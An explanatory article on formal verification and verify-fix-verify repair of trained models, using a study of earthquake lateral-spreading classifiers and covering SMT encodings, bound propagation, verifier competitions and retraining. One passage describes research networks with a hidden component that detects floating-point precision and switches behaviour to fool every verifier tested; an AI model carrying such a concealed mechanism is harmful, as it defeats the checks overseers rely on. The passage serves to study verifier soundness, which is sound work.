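# Correcting trained models by repeated verification, and the trade-off between accuracy and compliance

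## Trained models, specifications and the loop that connects them

A trained model is a function with internal numbers that a training algorithm has adjusted to make the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers usually judge the model by its accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on test examples that the algorithm never used. In many fields they also know rules that every answer should obey. For example, a lender's risk score should not fall when a risk factor rises, and a robot arm's predicted position should be one the arm can safely reach. Ordinary training does not enforce such rules, so a model can score well on test data while breaking them.

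A verify-fix-verify loop is a procedure for correcting a trained model that breaks specified rules. A tool checks the model against the rules and reports an input on which the model breaks one. An engineer or an algorithm uses that input to change the model, and the tool checks again. The loop stops when the tool proves that no violation remains, or when whoever runs it gives up.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) is the source of the running example. Kumar trained models to predict from four measurements of a site whether the ground there will spread sideways in an earthquake. One rule is that the models should predict no spreading where groundwater is more than 5 m below the surface. Kumar compared 33 variants and found none that combined accuracy above 80% with full compliance, which means satisfying all the rules. That result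 raises the question of whether accuracy and compliance conflict in general or only in those 33 models.

### Why high accuracy does not imply obedience

Kumar's baseline model is a tree ensemble, which sums the outputs of many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the site. It classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly but broke all four of the rules that Kumar checked. Both can be true because accuracy is an average over the sites in the test data, whereas a rule covers every possible site, including kinds that hardly appear in the data. One of the rules concerns sites with weak shaking far from any open edge, such as a river bank. Only 4 of the more than 5,800 training sites are like this. A model that misclassified all 4 would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy, so the data barely constrain the model's predictions for such sites.

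Rare inputs caused the same trouble in an older case. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella trained a small network to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from its six joint angles. All 141 training examples lay within a safe range of ±0.35 m. The typical error on held-out examples was 0.024 m, which they considered very satisfactory, and the largest was 0.123 m. Their tool found joint angles for which the network's output exceeded 0.55 m, although those errors would suggest a limit of about 0.47 m. The tightest range the tool could prove was ±0.575 m, about 64% wider than the safe range.

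*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) traces the gap between trained models and specifications to the goal of machine learning. A learning algorithm minimises a cost function, such as the misclassification rate, and tolerates some errors. There is usually no formal statement of what the trained model must never do.

### Specifications and their main forms

A specification supplies that statement. It is a rule, written in logic, that the model's output must obey for every input in a stated domain:

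$$\forall x \in X:\ P(x, f(x))$$

Here $x$ is an input, $f(x)$ is the model's output, $X$ is the domain and $P$ is the condition. (Some authors call a single rule a "property" and the whole list a "specification". Below, the list is called the specification set.) Kumar's domain is a four-dimensional box: groundwater depth from 0.37 to 6.05 m, distance to the nearest open edge from 0 to 3.29 km, slope from 0 to 10.5%, and peak ground acceleration, a measure of shaking, from 0.33 to 0.57 g. A proof applies only to inputs inside this box.

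Even a bounded box contains infinitely many inputs, which *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) identifies as a basic difficulty of the field. Passing tests on finitely many inputs therefore cannot prove that a model complies with its specification, unless some further argument covers the untested inputs. A single counterexample, meaning a concrete input (or pair of inputs) on which the model breaks the specification, is enough to show that it does not comply.

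The groundwater rule is an output threshold. Kumar's models produce a logit, a raw score that counts as a prediction of spreading when it is above zero. With $g$ for groundwater depth, the rule becomes

$$\forall x \in X:\ g > 5 \Rightarrow f(x) \le 0$$

The premise region is the part of the domain where the "if" half holds, here everything deeper than 5 m. The robot arm's safe range is also a threshold rule, and its premise region is the whole domain.

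A monotonicity specification fixes the direction in which the output may move. If $x$ and $x'$ describe the same site except that the shaking $p$ is stronger in $x'$, the predicted risk must not be lower:

$$\forall x, x' \in X \text{ that differ only in } p:\ p \le p' \Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x')$$

According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes rules of this kind in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

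Other specifications set a condition on several features at once. For example, Kumar's rule for remote, weakly shaken sites requires that the logit not be positive if the distance exceeds 2.5 km and the shaking is below 0.35 g. Combining conditions matters for repair because the most common training restriction, a monotone constraint, cannot express such a combination. It only lets the output move in one direction as a chosen feature rises.

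Robustness around one input is a local rule. *SpecRepair* (2021) defines it as stable classification within a given radius. If the correct class of an input $x_0$ is $c$, the network must still predict $c$ when each feature changes by at most $\epsilon$. For example, a slight change to the pixels in an image of a digit must not make the classifier predict a different digit. The rule covers only the neighbourhood of $x_0$, so *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) argues that local robustness cannot show whether a whole network is robust.

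Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) gives a strict version, in which all similar inputs must get the same class. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives an example of a violation, in which a model grants a loan to one applicant and refuses it to another who has the same age and salary and differs only in gender. Neither decision is wrong on its own, so the counterexample has to be the pair. A counterexample to monotonicity also has to be a pair of inputs.

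How strict such a rule is depends on how it defines "similar". Suppose that two applicants count as similar whenever their salaries differ by only a few euros. A chain of small steps then links any salary to any other, so a model that must give the same class at every step must give everyone the same class. Dwork and colleagues proposed a milder version that limits how fast the output may change as the input changes, so small differences can add up along the chain. The wording of a specification can therefore limit a model's accuracy before anyone has trained it.

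For some tasks, people cannot write down the rules. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they suspect that no one can write a specification for some learned components. They advise specifying the whole system instead, for instance by setting a minimum distance that the car must keep from any object. The tabular models in the running example are easier to specify, since each input is a quantity with a physical meaning and engineers have firm expectations about it.

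### Three measures of compliance

Authors use "compliance" for at least three different measurements. These measurements differ widely for the most tightly restricted of Kumar's 33 models, which has monotone constraints on all four features.

- Proof over the whole domain: the model fails. The solver found a site with groundwater at 5.003 m where the logit is +0.012, just on the wrong side of zero.
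- Share of specifications proved: three of four, or 75%.
- Share of sampled inputs that pass: 100%. Kumar took 120 site profiles, raised the shaking step by step in each while holding the other features fixed, and saw the predicted risk never fall. This test concerns the shaking rule only.

Sampling takes little computation and indicates roughly how widespread a violation is, but it can miss violations completely. Kumar evaluated the baseline model on a grid of 1.6 billion points, with 200 values for each feature, and found no breach of the rule about remote, weakly shaken sites. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid missed it because the violation occupied a strip about 5 m wide in the distance feature, where neighbouring grid points were more than 16 m apart. Pulina and Tacchella point out that sampling can give at best a probabilistic guarantee.

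A proof has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure the size of a violation. A model that breaks a rule in one thin strip of inputs fails just as one that breaks it everywhere does. The share of specifications proved gives partial credit, but it depends on how the author has divided up the list. One of Kumar's four rules is a special case of another, so any model that satisfies the broader rule is counted as satisfying two.

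These differences matter for the claim about the 33 variants. The chart behind that claim shows compliance with the shaking rule only, as measured on the 120 sampled profiles. Solver results for all four rules exist for five representative models.

### Comparing models on accuracy and compliance together

With two scores per model there is often no single best one. The standard way to compare them is Pareto dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on at least one. The models that no other model in the comparison dominates form the Pareto frontier. Four invented models show how this works:

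| Model | Accuracy | Specifications proved (of 4) | Full set proved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 84% | 0 | no |
| L | 78% | 2 | no |
| M | 75% | 2 | no |
| N | 70% | 4 | yes |

Which models are on the frontier depends on how compliance is defined. If it is the number of specifications proved, L dominates M, since it matches M on compliance and is more accurate. K, L and N remain on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how serious a violation would be. If only a proof of the full set counts, K and L have the same compliance score, and L drops off the frontier too because K is more accurate.

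It also changes when someone adds a model. A fifth model with 85% accuracy and all four specifications proved would dominate the other four and leave no trade-off in the table. Showing that no model can reach an empty corner of such a chart takes a separate argument, because the chart shows only that none of the compared models did.

### The repair problem

Compliance by itself is easy to get. A model that always returns a logit of −1 never predicts spreading, so it satisfies the groundwater rule and the rule about remote sites. It satisfies the shaking rule as well, because a constant never falls. It would also be right on about 58% of Kumar's sites, since that is the share that did not spread. Repair is therefore a problem with two parts: make the model obey every specification, and among the models that do, find the one with the smallest loss. (Loss is the measure of error that training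 minimises, and it stands in for accuracy.)

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write this down for a single rule. For a set of $k$ specifications it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i(f_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in X_i \text{ and every } i = 1, \dots, k$$

Here, $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $J$ for the loss. $X_i$ is the set of inputs to which specification $i$ applies, and $s_i$ is a function that is zero or positive exactly when the output obeys that specification. For the groundwater rule, $X_i$ contains all sites deeper than 5 m and $s_i$ is the logit with its sign reversed. If a specification compares two inputs, $x$ is the pair and $s_i$ takes both outputs. Some researchers choose a different $J$, such as the distance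 between the new and old weights, hoping that a small change will affect little else.

The constraints rule out some settings of $\theta$ and add none, so the lowest training loss among compliant models is at least as high as the lowest among all models. The formula does not determine whether accuracy on new data falls, or by how much.

### The loop and its origins

The repair problem contains one constraint for every input in $X_i$, hence infinitely many, and an ordinary optimiser cannot take them all in. Counterexample-guided repair gets around this by working with a short list. In the formulation of Boetius and colleagues, each round has two steps:

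1. Find the $\theta$ with the smallest loss (in practice a local minimum) that obeys the specifications on every counterexample collected so far.
2. Search the whole domain for an input on which the new model breaks a specification. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. If there is none, stop.

The search must end with a verifier, a tool that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Earlier rounds can use a falsifier instead, which looks for counterexamples faster but cannot prove their absence. In Kumar's looser version of the loop, an engineer studies the counterexamples and picks a remedy, such as retraining with monotone constraints, and the solver then tests whether the remedy was enough. Guidance for safety engineers by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, describes a similar cycle, in which counterexamples inform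 further data collection and training.

The idea came from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented a language in which a programmer leaves holes in a program and supplies a slow but trustworthy reference version. One solver fills the holes so that the program matches the reference on a few inputs. A second solver looks for an input on which the two still differ and adds it to those inputs, and the first solver then tries again. For a routine that reverses the order of the bits in a 64-bit word, the process finished after 59 rounds, although such a word can take 2⁶⁴ values. The process must eventually finish because the number of possible inputs is finite, but this guarantee does not extend to models with continuous inputs. A theoretical study of the method, *Are There Good Mistakes?*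 (2014), describes it as conceptually an iterative repair process.

Pulina and Tacchella combined verification and repair for neural networks, and noted that learning a network's weights resembles synthesising a simple program with adjustable parameters. Their tool checked a deliberately coarse approximation of the robot-arm network. When an input produced an output outside the safe range in the approximation but not in the network itself, the tool added that input to the training data, labelled with the network's own output, and retrained the network. The provable range shrank from ±0.575 m to ±0.45 m, still wider than the ±0.35 m they wanted. These inputs were weak spots rather than true counterexamples, so the procedure is a forerunner of the loop above.

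Boetius and colleagues credit a similar loop to *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020). The algorithm in that paper keeps a list of inputs on which the network is wrong, computes the smallest change to one layer of weights that corrects all of them, and runs the verifier again. Goldberger and colleagues tried it on a network that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still checking the network after the third change. They had corrected the known faults but had no proof that no others remained.

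A repaired model has to obey the specification across the whole domain, not just at the input where a violation was found. Kumar's solver found a site with groundwater at 5.001 m where the baseline model wrongly predicts spreading, with a logit of +0.065. The same model also predicts spreading, with 91% confidence, at a site with groundwater at 5.65 m. Adjusting the model until it classifies the first site correctly would not guarantee a correct prediction at the second. The successive counterexamples in the aircraft network were also far apart.

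An output correction, a layer or rule that changes the model's output where it would violate a specification, falls between the two. Suppose an engineer adds a line of code that replaces every positive logit with zero wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m. The line acts on one output at a time and does not change the weights, but it applies to the entire premise region. The combined system provably satisfies the groundwater rule, although the model alone still violates it.

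## How a verifier proves compliance or finds a violation

A specification covers infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can check a tree ensemble against it with a finite amount of work. Each split in a tree compares one feature with a fixed threshold, so the tree divides the input domain into boxes and returns a single number everywhere inside each box. Adding several trees gives more and smaller boxes, but still finitely many, and the model's logit is constant in each. To check a rule, the verifier must find out whether any box that overlaps the premise region has a forbidden output.

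### From trees to a formula

Kumar used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for this search. It takes a formula that combines logic and arithmetic, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. For the formula "$x_1 + x_2 > 10$ and $x_1 < 0$", one solution is $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 12$.

To put a model into this form, a program rewrites each tree as a nested if-then-else expression. With $p$ for shaking and $s$ for slope, a small tree might read

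$$h = \text{If}(p < 0.42,\ w_1,\ \text{If}(s < 0.05,\ w_2,\ w_3))$$

where each $w$ is the number stored at one of the tree's end points, its leaves. The logit is the sum of all the trees plus a constant. Kumar's training software stores that constant separately from the trees, and anyone who forgets it shifts every logit by the same amount. The baseline model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves between them, and all of them go into one expression with four unknowns.

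A solver looks for examples, so the specification has to become a statement about the existence of one. A rule fails exactly when some input breaks it. For the groundwater rule, the solver therefore receives the negation:

$$\exists x \in X:\ g > 5 \ \text{ and }\ f(x) > 0$$

Any values that satisfy this formula are a counterexample. If the solver establishes that no values do, it has proved the rule for the whole domain.

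Kumar works through an ensemble of two trees, where $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest open edge in kilometres:

$$h_1 = \text{If}(g \ge 2.5,\ \text{If}(p \ge 0.42,\ 0.05,\ -0.1),\ \text{If}(p \ge 0.42,\ 0.5,\ 0.3))$$

$$h_2 = \text{If}(\ell \ge 1.0,\ -0.3,\ 0.2)$$

The condition $g > 5$ leaves only the first half of $h_1$, so that tree returns 0.05 or −0.1. Four combinations remain:

| Shaking | Distance | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Logit |
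| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.42 g | below 1 km | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| below 0.42 g | 1 km or more | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.42 g or more | below 1 km | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.42 g or more | 1 km or more | 0.05 | −0.3 | −0.25 |

Two of the four break the rule, and the solver has to find only one. Kumar's example is a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, an open edge 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g, where the logit is 0.25. Neither tree tests the slope, so it can have any value. If $h_2$ returned −0.1 instead of 0.2 for nearby sites, the largest possible logit would be −0.05, and the table would prove compliance.

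Real ensembles have too many combinations of leaves to list. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* that even 10 trees with 64 leaves each allow about 10¹⁸ combinations. Most of these are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, and a solver can discard large groups of them at once. The solver always reaches an answer on formulas of this kind, but it may be slow, because the problem is NP-complete and every known method for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

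Verification is easier when a model has few features. The baseline model's trees contain 2,280 thresholds, and however these are divided among its four features, they cut the domain into at most about 10¹¹ boxes. The same number of thresholds spread over ten features could produce more than 10²³. Kumar's solver checked each rule on the baseline model within a second. It took 1,331 seconds to check the rule about remote, weakly shaken sites on an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which has the same four inputs but a much longer formula. An EBM adds up one curve per feature and one surface per pair of features.

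Devos and colleagues' program first removes branches that a query makes unreachable. For instance, a query about people aged 32 or older never needs the branch for people under 23. If the solver still runs out of time, the program splits the domain in two and tries each half separately. Someone who stops the program early at least knows in which parts of the domain the rule holds.

Devos, Meert and Davis also treated verification as an optimisation problem in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). Their tool, Veritas, looks for the largest logit in the premise region. If that maximum is zero or less, the model obeys the groundwater rule. Adding up the largest reachable leaf of every tree gives a quick upper bound. In the two-tree example this bound is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, which is exact, but the bound can also be too high. Suppose that $h_2$ tested shaking instead of distance and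 returned 0.08 below 0.42 g and −0.3 otherwise. The largest leaves would then add up to 0.13, but no site reaches both, because one needs strong shaking and the other needs weak shaking. The true maximum is −0.02, so the model complies. Veritas tightens the bound by building up combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. If it runs out of time, it can still report a range that contains the maximum, and an upper limit of zero or less proves that the model complies.

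### Checking monotonicity tree by tree

The shaking rule compares two sites, so the formula has to contain two copies of the model:

$$\exists x, x' \in X \text{ that differ only in } p:\ p < p' \ \text{ and }\ f(x) > f(x')$$

This doubles the length of the formula and can increase the solving time by far more than a factor of two. The query took 480 seconds for the tree ensemble that Kumar trained with monotone constraints.

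A short theorem gives a faster route. Let the model be a sum of parts, $f(x) = \beta_0 + g_1(x) + \dots + g_M(x)$, and suppose that no part ever falls as $p$ rises. Take any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in $p$, with $p \le p'$. Then $g_m(x) \le g_m(x')$ for every part, and adding up these inequalities gives

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m(x) \ \le\ \beta_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m(x') = f(x')$$

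If no tree's output ever falls, the whole model's output never falls either, so the solver can check each tree separately. This is as much a proof as checking the whole model at once. Kumar ran 100 small queries in a total of 0.6 seconds, about 800 times faster than the single large query.

An ensemble can be monotone even if some of its trees are not. Suppose that one tree's output rises by 0.3 when shaking passes 0.42 g, and another's falls by 0.1 at the same point. The second tree is not monotone, but the sum still rises by 0.2. A tree that fails its check therefore doesn't prove that the ensemble is in violation, and the verifier has to go back to the query with two copies of the ensemble. Checking each tree separately suits models trained with monotone constraints, because the training software applies the constraint inside every tree. In an ordinary boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects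 the errors of the earlier ones, so the outputs of some trees are likely to fall where others rise.

Kumar reports that the unconstrained EBM breaks the shaking rule and points to 272 places where its curve for shaking falls. Those falls alone do not prove a violation, because the surfaces for pairs of features could offset them. But the unconstrained EBMs also failed on 116 of the 120 sampled site profiles, and a drop in the model's full output along a profile is a counterexample to the rule.

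### Why the grid missed the violation

The grid of 1.6 billion points that missed a violation of the rule about remote, weakly shaken sites was the finest of a series that Kumar tried:

| Method | Points evaluated | Points in the premise region | Time | Violation found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, 30 values per feature | 810,000 | 18,900 | under 0.1 s | no |
| Grid, 100 values per feature | 100 million | 2.16 million | 1.7 s | no |
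| Grid, 200 values per feature | 1.6 billion | 32.6 million | 184 s | no |
| SMT solver | none | none | 0.19 s | yes |

The strip that every grid missed lies between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the nearest open edge, on ground with a slope below 0.05%. The finest grid has values at 2.496 km and 2.513 km, but none between them. The strip begins exactly where the rule begins, which suggests that one of the model's thresholds is near 2.505 km and that the model therefore predicts spreading 5 m too far.

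A uniform grid with points 5 m apart in distance, and as many values for each other feature, would need about 190 billion points and take around six hours at the speed of Kumar's largest run. This comparison slightly understates what testing can do, because about 98% of the points on the finest grid lay outside the premise region, where the rule cannot fail. Spreading the same 200 values over distances from 2.5 to 3.29 km would have put them 4 m apart, close enough to land in the strip, so a better-aimed grid might well have found this violation. To prove that there were no others, it would have needed a point in every one of the model's boxes that overlaps the premise region.

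### Neural networks

Neural networks need other methods because their output is not constant in boxes. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through an activation function. The most common one is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we know whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, a ReLU network reduces to a linear formula. But the number of cases to check can double with every neuron. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a standard set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

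Mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent these cases exactly. Let a neuron's input $a$ lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, and let $y$ be its output. A variable $z$ that can only be 0 or 1 records which case applies:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge a, \quad y \le u z, \quad y \le a - l(1 - z)$$

If $z = 1$, these conditions force $y = a$, and if $z = 0$, they force $y = 0$. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no such variable. The solver then searches for the network's largest output under all these conditions, much as Veritas does for trees. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, uses this encoding only for smaller networks.

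For larger ones, most leading tools start from bound propagation. They give up on the exact output and calculate a range that certainly contains it. In the simplest version, the tool carries an interval for each neuron from one layer to the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example of what this loses. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, and let

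$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z = y_1 + y_2$$

Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts $z$ between −4 and 4. But $z$ equals $2x_1$, so it really lies between −2 and 2. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent, even though they depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

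Linear bounds keep some of that information. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input $a$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$,

$$\alpha a \ \le\ \text{ReLU}(a)\ \le\ \frac{u(a - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Suppose a network with two neurons computes $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the specification is $f(x) \le 0.6$. The network meets the specification because $f$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays level.

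- Intervals: the first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so $f(x) \le 1$. This is not enough.
- Linear bounds: the first ReLU is at most $(x + 1)/2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second is at least $(x - 0.5)/2$. Subtracting gives $f(x) \le 0.75$, which is closer but still not enough.
- Splitting the domain at $x = 0$: on the left half both ReLUs are zero, so $f(x) = 0$. On the right half the first ReLU is exactly $x$ and the second is at least $x - 0.5$, so $f(x) \le 0.5$. Both halves satisfy the rule.

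The last step is branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces, where straight lines fit better, and tries again. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether one neuron's input is positive. If the rule had been $f(x) \le 0.4$, splitting could not have produced a proof, and trying a few points in the right half would have turned up a counterexample such as $x = 1$.

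Li and colleagues describe the usual order of work. A falsifier first starts from many inputs at once and moves each in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If it finds nothing, the tool makes one pass of bound propagation, which takes little computation. The tool then splits the domain into pieces and keeps searching them for counterexamples. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at the same time.

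### When the verdict is "unknown"

Vorobyov and Ilyushin distinguish soundness, which means a verifier never reports a proof of something false, from completeness, which means it reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. In the example above, it would have stopped at 0.75 without an answer. Branch and bound makes the method complete in principle, but in practice every run has a time limit, and the verifier returns "unknown" when that limit passes.

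An unknown verdict leaves a verify-fix-verify loop stuck because it provides neither a counterexample to add to the list nor a proof that would allow the loop to stop. The model may obey the rule while the bounds are too loose to show it, or it may break the rule somewhere the falsifier did not reach. An engineer can allow more time, verify the domain piece by piece, or retrain the model to tighten its bounds. Counting "unknown" as a pass would mean relying on the falsifier's failure to find a violation, which is evidence from samples and not a proof.

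Wrong verdicts do more damage than missing ones, and a false proof is worse than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it, but a false proof ends the loop with a faulty model, and nothing reveals the mistake. In the 2026 competition, a correct verdict earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and an incorrect verdict lost 150. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track and gave one wrong answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108 and had no wrong answers on record. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 verdicts that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

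A verifier's success in the competition is not a direct guide to its success on other networks, because the people who propose the problems choose them with the tools' abilities in mind, and some remove the easy cases in advance.

### How large a model can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and classifies images. We can infer little from its size about rules like Kumar's, because its specifications concern small changes to a particular image, sometimes to a single pixel. Another set of problems in the competition requires a rule to hold for every state of a control system, which is closer to a specification over a whole domain. The networks in that set have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

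Even local rules can be too hard to verify in the time allowed. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness checks for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) ran out of time, and the rate for the worst classifier was 14%. A loop that repeats such checks after every change to the model spends this time again in each round, unless it can reuse earlier work.

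Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin studied a small digit-recognition network with 1.5 megabytes of weights. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes of the lower lines (the $\alpha$ in the formula above) took up about 1.5 gigabytes, because the tool stores separate slopes for every piece it is working on. Splitting the weights between two graphics processors saved no memory, because the weights used so little of it.

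Monotonicity and individual fairness compare a network's outputs on two inputs, but the standard format for stating verification problems could not describe two runs of the same network. Researchers had to build the comparison into the network itself. A new version of the format, released in 2026, can describe both runs, and the competition used it for a set of monotonicity problems on the aircraft networks.

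*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) reports that its method is practical for up to 25 trees with a depth of up to 20, on data with few features. Kumar cites a 2026 method by Varshney and colleagues that handles 800 trees but checks only how sensitive the output is to chosen features.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about a model that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after every step. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of the steps matters too. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025)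 uses the sums above to explain why a proof about the exact model need not hold for the deployed one.

Rounding can break a rule that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, $x / (1 + |x|)$, never falls as $x$ rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the output is 0.9375 at $x = 15$ but about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.00000286$. A difference this small would rarely matter by itself, but Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden part that detects the precision or order of the additions and changes the network's behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested, because the harmful behaviour did not exist in the exact-arithmetic model.

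One answer is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest of which were networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%, so this approach is not ready for use in a loop of verification and correction.

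Rounding also makes it less clear what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the stated domain. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

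Kumar converted the thresholds and features to 32-bit numbers before passing them to the solver, and confirmed every counterexample on the actual model. A proof can't be checked this way, but for tree ensembles the remaining risk from rounding is small. Adding 100 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, with a running total near 1, causes an error of at most around 0.00001, while the narrowest violation Kumar reports has a logit of +0.012. To be safe, an engineer can prove a slightly stricter rule, such as that the logit is at most −0.001 wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m. The tree-by-tree proof of monotonicity does not need this margin, provided that the program always adds the trees in the same order and with the same precision. Rounding never puts a larger number below a smaller one, so if every tree's output stays level or rises, every rounded running total does too. This argument does not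 apply to SoftSign, because it divides one rising quantity by another.

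## Fixing a model by retraining it

One way to fix a model after finding a counterexample is to retrain it with something changed. An engineer can add the counterexample to the training data, add a penalty for violations to the loss, or prevent the training algorithm from building a model that breaks the rule. For language models that write programs, an engineer can also train only on programs that a verifier has accepted. The choice affects how much the engineer knows about the new model before the next check.

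### Adding counterexamples to the training data

A counterexample needs a correct label before it can be used for training, but it comes only with the model's wrong output. The label is clear for the groundwater rule because the model has two classes and the rule excludes one of them. The site with groundwater at 5.001 m therefore enters the training data as "no spreading". Labeling is harder for the shaking rule, whose counterexample is a pair of sites where the model gives the more strongly shaken one the lower risk score. At least one of the two scores must be wrong, but the rule doesn't determine which.

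Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, choose the label that changes the network's output least. For a counterexample $x$ with output $y$, they solve

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_j s_j^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (x,\ y + s) \text{ obeys the specification}$$

and use $y + s$ as the label. Their example is a small network that computes

$$N(x) = 2 - \max(0,\ 2x + 8) + 5\max(0,\ -3x - 7)$$

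with the rule that the output must not be positive when $x \le 0$. At $x = -3$ the output is 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. The smallest shift that satisfies the rule is −10, so the new training example is the input −3 with the label 0. For a pair of inputs, the method moves both outputs. If two risk scores of 0.8 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, both sites get the label 0.7.

A label close to the old output preserves some of what the network learned from the data, but it is still a guess. It also lies exactly at the limit of what the rule allows, so a small fitting error in the wrong direction makes the network break the rule again.

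Zavatteri and colleagues tried this on a network for a household robot. The network uses 28 facts about a room to predict how appropriate people would find eight actions, such as vacuuming or carrying drinks. The training data contain 8,840 scenes with averaged human ratings. One rule is that mopping the floor must be the least appropriate action whenever a child is within 0.6 m. In each round, the verifier supplied up to 50 counterexamples. A program relabelled them, added up to 20 noisy copies of each, and trained a new network from random weights. All 15 combinations of network shape and learning rate ended with a proof that the network complied, after 16 to 65 rounds. The test loss ranged from 0.059 to 0.066 before these rounds and from 0.061 to 0.067 after them.

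Compliance appears to have reduced accuracy very little, but this may be because the networks give nearly the same ratings for every scene. Constant ratings with mopping at the bottom satisfy the rule, and in 12 of the 15 runs the final loss was 0.066 or 0.067, whatever the shape of the network. Comparing these losses with that of a constant prediction would settle this, but Zavatteri and colleagues do not give that figure. The human ratings also conflict with the rule. A child was close enough for the rule to apply in about 2% of the scenes, and in three quarters of those, people did not rate mopping lowest, so a compliant network's ratings have to differ from theirs.

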